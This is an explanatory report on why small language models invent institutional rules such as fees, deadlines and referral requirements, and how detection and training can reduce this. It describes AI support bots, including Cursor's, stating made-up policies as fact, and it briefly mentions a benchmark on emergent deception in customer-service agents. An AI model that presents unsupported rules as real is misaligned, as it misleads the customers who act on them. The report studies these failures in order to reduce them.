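# Hallucinated rules in small language models: causes, detection and preference training

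## What a hallucinated rule is

A hallucinated rule is a statement about what an institution requires, allows, covers or charges that the institution's rules do not support. Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, sometimes produce such statements when they answer questions for an insurer, a clinic, a shop or a public office. For example, a model might tell a patient who asks about an appointment that the clinic requires 48 hours' notice of a cancellation, when the clinic has no such rule.

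*HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, defines a hallucination as any output that looks credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the text the model received. Hallucinated rules are a narrow category of hallucination, and they are hard to catch because general knowledge is little help. Someone who reads the wrong capital city for a country may notice the error, but a customer who reads about an invented 90-day window usually can't, because they asked the institution's assistant to find out what the rule was.

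### The Cedar example

Cedar Health Plan is a fictional insurer whose plan document contains only three rules. A specialist visit costs $40, the plan covers 20 physical-therapy visits a year, and it covers out-of-network care only in emergencies. A member asks Cedar's assistant whether a visit to a dermatologist needs a referral, and the model answers, "Yes, a referral from your primary-care doctor, valid for 90 days."

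If Cedar has no referral rule anywhere else either, the answer contains two inventions, a requirement and an expiry date for it. The answer is quite believable because many real American health plans require referrals. Gartner (2025) collected 8,311 legal, medical and insurance documents in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* and points out that the facts deciding a coverage dispute vary by state, insurer and type of insurance, and change over time. The Cedar answer might well be true of some other plan.

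A better answer would be that the plan document does not mention referrals and that member services can confirm. This is called abstention, which means stating that the answer is unknown or absent from the source instead of answering. Replying "No, you don't need one" would be unsupported even if it happened to be true, because the document supports neither "yes" nor "no". Abstention is a mistake when the source contains the answer. If the member asks how many physical-therapy visits the plan covers and the model replies that the document does not specify, that is a false abstention, because the document gives the number as 20.

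Hallucinated rules come in several kinds, and Cedar's three rules are enough to illustrate them all.

| Kind | What the assistant might write | What the Cedar document contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented requirement | "You need a referral to see a dermatologist." | Nothing on referrals |
| Invented exclusion | "We don't cover physical therapy for sports injuries." | 20 visits a year, with no exception by cause |
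| Invented entitlement | "Your first specialist visit each year is free." | $40 for a specialist visit |
| Altered amount or deadline | "We cover 30 physical-therapy visits a year." | 20 visits |
| Invented procedure | "Upload Form B to the member portal before your visit." | No form and no portal |
| Citation of a clause that does not exist | "Under Section 4.2, specialist care requires approval." | No Section 4.2 |

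Who is harmed depends on the kind of invented rule. An invented requirement sends the member to an unnecessary doctor's appointment. An invented exclusion may keep someone from treatment the plan would have paid for, and Cedar may never hear about it because the member doesn't file a claim. Invented entitlements tend to surface sooner, when the bill arrives.

False citations deserve extra suspicion because they make the other kinds harder to doubt. The best evidence comes from programming, not insurance. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) compared 17 models on invented features in computer code, and the largest models' fabricated answers included details typical of real documentation, such as a version number or a quotation from a vendor's manual. Citing Section 4.2 would make an invented Cedar rule more believable in the same way.

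An answer can be partly right and still contain a hallucinated rule. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents in eight domains, including health-insurance claims, and its grading instructions handle such answers sensibly. Graders must count any fee, deadline, required step, eligibility bar or system limitation that the policy does not support, even when the answer's conclusion is correct. So if Cedar's assistant rightly declines to cover a routine visit outside the network but adds a $25 processing fee, the fee is a hallucinated rule. The same instructions do not count an omission as a false claim. An assistant that never mentions an available benefit has not stated a rule, though it may mislead the member badly.

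### Neighbouring errors

Whether a rule is hallucinated depends on the institution's actual rules, but a model, or anyone checking its answers, usually has only documents to go by. A knowledge base is the collection of documents and records that a deployed assistant is supposed to answer from. A supported claim is a single factual statement backed by the evidence available to the model. A claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported.

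An unsupported claim is not always a hallucinated rule, because some true rules are missing from the documents. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found many such rules in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, which covers customer support for a scheme that pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. They checked 8,680 factual claims from human operators' past replies against the knowledge base and customer records. One operator had mentioned a 96-hour period for a status update. The checking program could find no source for it, and an editor then added the rule to the knowledge base. The program classed about 580 of the claims as general rules or instructions missing from the documents. That figure is probably somewhat high, since the developers had tuned the program to flag too much rather than too little. A model that had guessed "96 hours" would have been right by luck,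 but a checker with only the documents would have marked it wrong.

A model can also state a wrong rule without inventing it, if its documents are outdated. If Cedar's old brochure is still in the knowledge base and gives the specialist fee as $30, a model that answers "$30" is repeating a rule Cedar no longer has, and the remedy is to fix the files. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) includes both missing and conflicting rules in a simulated online retailer. A developer must write a support agent's policy from transcripts, email archives and slide decks, but a few rules appear in no document, and on a few other points the documents contradict each other and only the client knows which version is current. Real institutions' files probably often have similar gaps and contradictions, which makes "the actual rules" a less clear standard than it sounds.

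Misapplying a real rule is also different from inventing one. Suppose a Cedar member has a slow-growing mole and the assistant calls it an emergency, so that an out-of-network visit would count as covered. The emergency rule is real, but it doesn't apply to this case. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, tells graders how to judge cases where two real policies could apply, such as one for same-day flight changes and one for missed flights. The grader has to check the timeline, and an agent that picks the more favourable policy while the customer is still within its window commits no violation. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) doesn't fully separate misapplied rules from invented ones. Its 1,000 hallucination test cases were built from the customer-service records of the Chinese technology company ByteDance.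 The category "misuse of retrieved results", with 321 cases, includes both misapplied knowledge and invented details. Another 481 cases fall under "factual hallucination", which covers any claim that departs from objective facts or real business information, so an outdated fee would presumably qualify. A hallucination rate from such a test is therefore an upper bound on the rate of hallucinated rules, which may be much lower.

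An assistant can also break its operator's instructions while telling the truth. In the bonus scheme that Stoianov and colleagues studied, the agent could look up the bonus due to the customer who sent an invitation, but was not supposed to tell the invited friend the amount. An agent that did so would make a fully supported claim and still violate a rule. Lying differs from all of these because a liar knows the real rule and states something else.

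### Two public cases

The better documented of two well-known cases is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. A screenshot shows that the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page on the airline's website that explained this policy.

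Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

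The chatbot's reply fits the table's category of an invented entitlement, but it is much less certain that a language model invented it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision describes it only as an automated system. According to National Magazine, an airline spokesperson later said the company had developed the bot before generative AI became available. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the possibility of a rule-based bot with an inaccurate or outdated script. If so, this well-known example of a hallucinated rule came from an error in the script.

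The second case did involve AI. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming assistant from the company Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched between computers. One wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam". As eWeek quotes it, the email presented "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces a Reddit note in which the co-founder Michael Truell wrote, "We have no such policy." *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that some users were already cancelling their subscriptions by then. The logouts apparently came from a software fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. The company refunded the customer who raised the issue and began to label AI-written support emails.

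The customer had asked about a malfunction, not a rule, and the bot gave a rule as the explanation. A test set in which every question begins "Am I allowed to..." would miss this kind of case.

The two cases show that customers act on such statements, and that at least one tribunal has made a company pay for them. Neither case shows that small models are to blame. Air Canada's bot was apparently not a language model, and Goldman's account of the Cursor incident does not identify the model or its size.

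### Parameters, training and retrieval

A language model takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which appears in several experiments, has about eight billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics card. There is no official cutoff for a small language model, but this report uses the term for models with up to about 10 billion parameters.

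Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents, and each prediction leads to a slight adjustment of its parameters. The collection contains many insurance documents, so a pretrained model can continue one convincingly, but it may not include Cedar's.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. For Cedar these might be several thousand past replies by its human staff; Gao and colleagues used between 185,000 and 363,000 examples in each fine-tuning stage. Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). For the dermatologist question, the chosen answer could be the one that admits the document does not mention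 referrals, and the rejected answer the one with the 90-day referral. Training then makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this directly from the pairs, without first training a separate model to score answers.

None of this has to put Cedar's rules into the parameters, because the assistant can look them up. In retrieval, a search program finds the passages in the knowledge base that are most relevant to the member's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The search can be simple. The agent that Stoianov and colleagues built searches 12 files, about 47,000 tokens in total, for lines that contain the search words and returns a handful of short excerpts. Retrieval doesn't change the parameters, so the assistant can still draw on what it learned in training as well as the retrieved passages, and its answer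 doesn't show which of them a given claim came from. Cedar's 90 days can only have come from training.

### Why institutions use small models

The strongest models are large, and most institutions reach them over the internet through another company's service, paying by the amount of text. A small model can run on the institution's own machines. Stoianov and colleagues wanted an in-house agent for exactly these reasons: to control running costs and to avoid depending on an outside service. Privacy pulls in the same direction. Their finished agent runs on the company's own infrastructure, and whenever they used external models during development they first had to replace names, contact details and customer identifiers with made-up substitutes. An insurer or a clinic would face the same chore with more delicate data. (Their agent has 27 billion parameters, so it is above the line for a small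 model, but the argument applies with more force below it.)

Speed matters because the customer is waiting. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B took 3.8 seconds on average to complete a response, Qwen3-Max, a far larger model in the same family, took 7.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also much larger than Qwen3-8B, took 18.0. Size explains only part of such gaps, because response time also depends on the provider's hardware and how much reasoning a model writes before it answers.

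In the same tests, before any special training, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 45.3 percent of cases and GPT-5.2 in 16.5 percent. The first figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers would get wrong answers, because human experts picked the test conversations from past sessions with safety problems, and the count includes every kind of hallucination in the study, not only invented rules. The two models also differ in maker and training, so a comparison within one family is a fairer test of size. That comparison shows a smaller difference, with Qwen3-14B, which has nearly twice the parameters of Qwen3-8B, still hallucinating in 41.4 percent of cases.

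## Why a model guesses rules it never learned

Without the plan document, a model can answer a question about Cedar only from what it learned in training. Sentences like "You need a referral from your primary-care doctor" appear thousands of times in web pages, brochures and forum posts, while a small insurer's terms may appear on one page of the training text or on none. The model therefore learns what health-plan rules usually look like, but not which ones Cedar has.

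*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can work out a systematic fact, such as which of two numbers is larger, from a rule it has learned from other examples. No such rule exists for an arbitrary fact, and the paper's example is whether a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. An insurer's terms are much closer to arbitrary facts than to systematic ones. A model can't work out from thousands of other plans whether Cedar's referrals last 60 days or 90, or whether Cedar has referrals at all. Court decisions are similarly local, and *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models' hallucination rates on legal questions varied with the level of the court, its jurisdiction and the prominence of the case.

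### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a pretrained model states false arbitrary facts. Their proof builds on a method dating back to Alan Turing for estimating, from a large sample of text, the chance that the next statement concerns something new. The estimate is the share of statements in the sample about things that appear exactly once. If many things have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared yet.

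In an invented example, a referral at each of 1,000 health plans lasts a fixed number of days, with every number from 1 to 365 equally likely. The training text contains 1,000 statements of these periods. In those statements, 100 well-known plans appear seven times each, 300 plans appear once each, and 600 never appear. The plans that appear once account for 30 percent of the statements, so about 30 percent of further statements from the same source should concern the 600 missing plans. If the model produces statements about missing plans as often as the source does, about 30 percent of its output concerns periods that were not in its training text. A guess is right one time in 365, so the error rate is also about 30 percent.

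The 300 plans that appear once only help estimate how much is missing, and the model may have memorised them all. The 30 percent is an average over questions asked in the same proportions as the training text. If members of all 1,000 plans asked equally often, 60 percent of the questions would concern the 600 missing plans. Cedar's assistant gets questions only about Cedar, so if Cedar is one of the 600, the model guesses every time.

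Assuming that the model covers missing plans as often as the source does means assuming a form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the probability it gives to a group of statements is close to how often they occur in real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because correcting any simple mismatch between the two would help it predict the training text better.

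Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reached the bound by a more general route, which connects generating statements with classifying them. They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test. It computes the probability of a statement and labels it valid if the probability is above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

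$$\text{generation error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, $|E|$ the number of possible errors and $\delta$ the model's miscalibration at the threshold.

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to bad output. If it gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, it will generate that statement at least that often. If it leaves true statements below the threshold, it will also generate errors, because a calibrated model gives everything below the threshold about as much total probability as those statements have in real text. True statements can take up only a little of that probability, since they are few and each one is below the threshold, so most of it goes to errors. A model that can't tell Cedar's real referral period from 364 wrong ones will therefore generate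 wrong ones.

Applied to arbitrary facts, the argument gives a bound that holds with at least 99 percent probability:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{m} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. In the invented example, $s$ is 30 percent and $m$ is 364, so $2/m$ lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. But with $N$ at 1,000, the sampling term is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, which makes the bound useless for a collection this small. With far more text, the bound approaches about 30 percent. For 100 million statements about various local rules, with the same share appearing once, the sampling term shrinks to about 1.5 points and a perfectly calibrated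 model would err at least 28 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about $s$, so the bound is close to the best possible for large collections.

Many local rules don't fit the formula well. "Do I need a referral?" has only one wrong answer, so $2/m$ equals 2 and the bound is uninformative. If every plan used 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, $m$ would be 3 and the bound would again be uninformative, although a random guess would be wrong three times out of four. The proof also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of each other, whereas real insurers copy one another and prefer round numbers. A model can exploit such patterns. If 80 percent of plans required referrals (another invented number), a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong about 20 percent of the plans missing from its training data. One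 that answered "yes" at random 80 percent of the time would be wrong about 32 percent of them. Exploiting patterns therefore lowers the average error rate, but it doesn't help members of unusual plans.

The proof also makes generous assumptions: all the training data is true, there is only one way to write each fact, and users ask the kinds of questions that the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail, as they do on the real web.

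Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models simple enough to control completely. They took film facts from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often facts repeated across samples of 10,000. They then trained models that choose each item based only on the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

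They also fine-tuned four language models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, on invented biographies, and this time deliberately made some of them less calibrated. In T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40 percent. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition cut them by only 8 to 10 percent. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so the smaller reduction is probably a better guide to what repetition would do in them.

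### When a common pattern displaces a rarer fact

The statistical argument concerns facts that were absent from the model's training text, but a model can also get a rule wrong when the rule was included. Suppose the training text contained Cedar's web page, which lists a limit of 20 physical-therapy visits, but most other plans in the text allow 30. When asked how many visits Cedar covers, the model may answer 30.

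*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect knowledge overshadowing. When two sets of statements differ in only a few distinctive words, the model gives the answer that belongs to the more common set. In the paper's example, a model asked about a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens, so that they knew exactly how often everything appeared. They counted how often a model gave the common answer to the rarer question and divided that by how often it gave the common answer where it was correct. They varied three things:

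- how many times more often the common statements appeared, from 2:1 to 100:1
- the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinctive part, from 1:1 to 100:1
- the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters

The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each. For popularity, the formula is

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\!\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where $R$ is the relative error rate, $P$ is the popularity ratio, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1. This is bad news for local rules, since a small insurer is on the wrong side of a very large ratio. Prompt length works against it as well. In "How many therapy visits does Cedar cover?" only one word in seven separates Cedar from every other plan.

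Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted lines to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts about places, times and other matters, written in ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0 percent of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points if that rate were 50 percent. The formula is harder to apply to real insurance rules because nobody can count every phrasing of "most plans require referrals" on the web. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure popularity precisely in large, messy collections.

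The rarer fact is often still recoverable. One method compares a model's predictions with and without the distinctive word, then boosts the answers that depend on it. On a set of overshadowed questions about time, this raised Llama-2-7B-chat's share of exact answers from 41.4 to 65.0 percent without further training. The method can't help with a fact the model never learned, so if Cedar's page was missing from the training text, emphasising "Cedar" won't produce the number 20.

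Larger models showed more overshadowing in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so absorb rare facts into common patterns, but they did not test this directly.

### The option of not answering

A model that replies "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact will not invent one. Kalai and colleagues describe a system like this that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The system doesn't contradict their bound because it is badly calibrated, giving that reply far more often than it appears in the training text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

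Pretraining does little to teach a model to abstain. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence to admit ignorance if its training text contains no such sentences. People who don't know a plan's referral period rarely publish a page about it. The model therefore has to learn to abstain in later training, which may discourage abstention if the developers' tests reward lucky guesses.

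Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that a model that keeps answering can't avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration. Their innovation rate is the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. If true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and nothing in the data separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, then new statements are almost always false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

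Abstaining also reduces the range of things a model can say. According to Kalai and colleagues, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or fails to cover all the valid ones. Losing breadth is a serious drawback for a general chatbot, but Cedar's assistant has only a few topics to cover, and an insurer could accept a model that can't discuss poetry or cooking. So the objection is strongest for narrow assistants, provided that someone can train the model to notice when it lacks a fact.

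### Familiar names

Some models have an internal mechanism for noticing when they don't know something, and it can fail in ways that matter for institutions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's chatbot model. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and studied how they strengthen or suppress each other.

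When the researchers used the model as a plain text predictor and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it the same thing as a chatbot, it apologised and said it could not find a sports figure of that name. The tracing suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever someone asks the chatbot a question. Features for known people and known answers suppress that group. Michael Jordan's name activates these known-answer features, and the model answers "Basketball". Batkin's name is unknown, so the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

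A real mistake followed the same pattern. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper when asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the researchers on the project. Karpathy's name had partly activated the known-name features even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

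A member of a nationally famous insurer might ask how long a referral lasts under one of its regional plans. The model has met the insurer's name many times, so the name may suppress "can't answer" even if the regional plan never appeared in the training text. The model would then answer with a typical period. An obscure name like Cedar might leave the default in place, in which case the model would be more likely to guess a famous insurer's local terms than an unknown insurer's. This is only a prediction, because Lindsey and colleagues examined athletes and researchers, not insurers. It would be easy to test by asking the same question under familiar and invented names.

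The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found internal signals that separate known from unknown names. Changing those signals could make a model refuse questions about people it knew or invent details about people it didn't. The signals came from an analysis of the base model but also worked in the chat version, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism. However, Lindsey and colleagues needed unusually strong interventions to get clear effects, and switching on the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. They also estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

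Small models seem to have useful internal signals too. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. Two of their three question sets came with passages to read, and the third consisted of open questions with no definite answer. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the gap between the scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81 percent of the time on average. But the answer token still scored higher than the abstention token on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

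In all ten models, components in the earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and later components counteracted it, often too weakly. A small add-on program that used these components' activity raised the rate of correct choices between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points and cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Some unsupported answers therefore come from poor use of information the model already has.

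### Model size

Small models have fewer parameters in which to store facts, but this alone does not explain why they invent rules. A model states a false fact only if it lacks the true one and answers anyway, and size affects these two conditions differently.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured the steps separately. Its 6,000 difficult questions cover business, law, health and other fields, and models answer from memory, under instructions to abstain unless they are confident. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39 percent accuracy and an 81 percent hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had only 16 percent accuracy but a lower hallucination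 rate of 26 percent. The Decoder, a news site, reported that accuracy correlated strongly with size across the tested models and the hallucination rate did not.

Small models differ just as much from one another. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B on questions about people, places and other entities, and both matched the correct description 38.8 percent of the time. Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often as Llama because it hardly ever abstained. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind *AA-Omniscience*, reported a similar contrast between MiniCPM5-2B and the larger Qwen3.5 9B. The table converts the published rates into shares of all questions, so the *AA-Omniscience* figures are approximate.

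| Source | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KGHaluBench* | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| *KGHaluBench* | Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| Artificial Analysis | MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 16% | 69% | 15% |
| Jackson and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | 16% | 22% | 62% |
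| Jackson and colleagues | GPT-5, high setting (size unpublished) | 39% | 49% | 12% |

Qwen3.5 9B knew twice as many answers as MiniCPM5-2B and gave more than three times as many wrong ones. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking in September 2026, at 1 percent, because it declined most questions. Artificial Analysis noted in May 2026 that other models below 2 billion parameters typically attempt a large proportion of the questions and hallucinate at high rates.

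Size may still help a model recognise when it can't answer a question. Within each model family that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger version was generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Differences in training can outweigh this advantage when comparing models from different families.

For an insurer like Cedar, whether a model abstains matters more than how much it has learned. A larger model may well have learned more about famous insurers, whose terms appear often in its training text. It can't have learned terms that were never in that text, and when asked about them, a 9-billion-parameter model that guesses is worse than a 2-billion-parameter model that abstains.

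## How fine-tuning teaches a model to state rules it cannot check

An insurer that wants a small model to answer like its own staff can train it on replies they have already written. Suppose a Cedar member asks when a reimbursement will arrive. A human agent opens the claim file, sees that the payment went out on Monday, and writes, "It will reach you within four days." The reply is true and useful, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce it. But the training example doesn't include the claim file, so nothing in the model's input supports "four days".

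The training calculation measures only the probability the model assigns to each token of the human's reply, not where the facts in that reply came from. The model can raise that probability by memorising the reply, which won't help the next member, or by learning to answer questions about reimbursements with a short, definite period. Once it has learned to do this, it will state such periods to members whose claim files it has never seen. Those members will probably take the period for a rule about how fast Cedar pays.

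### What the staff can see

Stoianov and colleagues' audit of 2,760 support replies from a bonus scheme gives an idea of how common such examples are. The replies contained 8,680 factual claims, about three per reply. A checking program running on GPT-5.2 found full support in the knowledge base and customer records for 74.8 percent of them. A single gap left a reply unresolved, and only 54.8 percent of the replies had no gaps.

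About 2,190 claims lacked full support. Roughly 1,130 concerned details that were missing, incomplete or ambiguous in customer records, such as the deadline for one person's bonus. About 580 were general rules missing from the documents, and about 480 concerned how the service operates, such as whether the company can reconsider a decision or when support will respond. The last two groups make up about 12 percent of all claims, including those with full support. A model that learns to copy one of these claims exactly may state a true rule, but it also learns to state rules without a source.

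In a check on 100 examples, about a third of the gaps the program flagged were false alarms, and it missed a tenth of the real ones. If those rates held for the whole audit, the share of claims without full support would be between 18 and 19 percent, not 25. Few of the flagged claims seem to have been operator errors, which a manual review found in no more than about 5 percent of the examples inspected. Although the replies were mostly correct, they would still have been poor training examples.

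Better documents can close part of the gap. In a pilot with a smaller knowledge base, the program found support for 60.0 percent of the claims and questions it checked, and after the revisions it found support for 75.9 percent. The program's instructions also changed in between, so the documents may not explain all of the increase. Some records are open only to human staff, and better documentation can't give the model access to them.

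### Deleting the unsupported claims

A simple remedy is to delete from the training replies whatever the model could not have known. Stoianov and colleagues had a language model rewrite each operator's reply in the same style, using only supported claims, and fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B on the results. They also tried examples from a larger teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which handled real support conversations with the same tools the trained model would have. The teacher sometimes invented things, so in one version they removed every example in which a judge model, a language model that checks another model's answers, found a hallucination.

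They tested the results on 500 conversations that the company's older bot had failed to handle. Intent match is the share of the model's responses that addressed the customer's need. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that contained an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule.

| Training examples | Intent match | Hallucination rate | Cases answered in text |
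|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Rewritten operator replies | 55.2% | 23.7% | 74.6% |
| Teacher examples, unfiltered | 78.3% | 19.5% | 70.5% |
| Teacher examples, filtered | 80.4% | 13.6% | 60.2% |

The rewritten replies scored 55.2 percent on intent match, against 80.4 percent for the filtered teacher examples. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that the deleted claims were often the ones the customer needed. If an editor removes "within four days" from the Cedar reply, the rest may be fully supported and still not answer the question. A better example would show the model looking up another record, asking the member a question or handing the conversation to a person, but editing the final message can't add those steps. The researchers did not measure how useful the rewritten replies were before training on them, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

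Training on the rewritten replies also left a higher hallucination rate than training on the teacher examples, possibly because the rewriting drew on the full knowledge base, while the model in each example had retrieved only parts of it. Some claims would still have appeared without their evidence.

All three fine-tuned versions hallucinated much less than the untrained model, so imitation did far more good than harm, but it did not eliminate hallucination. Human assessors reviewed 800 live conversations handled by the model trained on filtered examples and found unsupported factual claims, such as amounts, deadlines or eligibility conditions, in 5.0 percent of its answers. Stoianov and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can reproduce a fact from the teacher's answers without doing the search that produced it. They later used a reward for claims supported by what the model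 had retrieved.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Cedar could avoid customer records and train its model on questions about published rules, such as "How many physical-therapy visits does Cedar cover?" with the answer "20". But if that rule was not in the pretraining text, the model has no basis for this answer either. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up.

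Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on Google's PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized model in its family. To find out what the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

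The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

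Accuracy is in percent, and $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of that half, its accuracy falls by about four percentage points. The damage was worst for the model trained only on unknown examples. Its accuracy on questions about the facts it had known best fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes.

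These losses concern facts the model used to know, which may not worry Cedar much, since an insurance assistant doesn't need to remember who founded a church. Questions the model could never answer matter more, and *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied those. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises that paper as finding that a fine-tuned model responds to unknown questions by imitating the answers that accompanied unknown examples in its training data. If Cedar's examples answer unfamiliar questions with a number of days, the model will tend to answer other unfamiliar questions that way too. By the same logic, examples that abstain on unfamiliar questions should encourage abstention. The 2025 paper also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable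 in unrelated contexts, so a 90-day claims deadline might appear in an answer about referrals.

### Why new facts damage old ones

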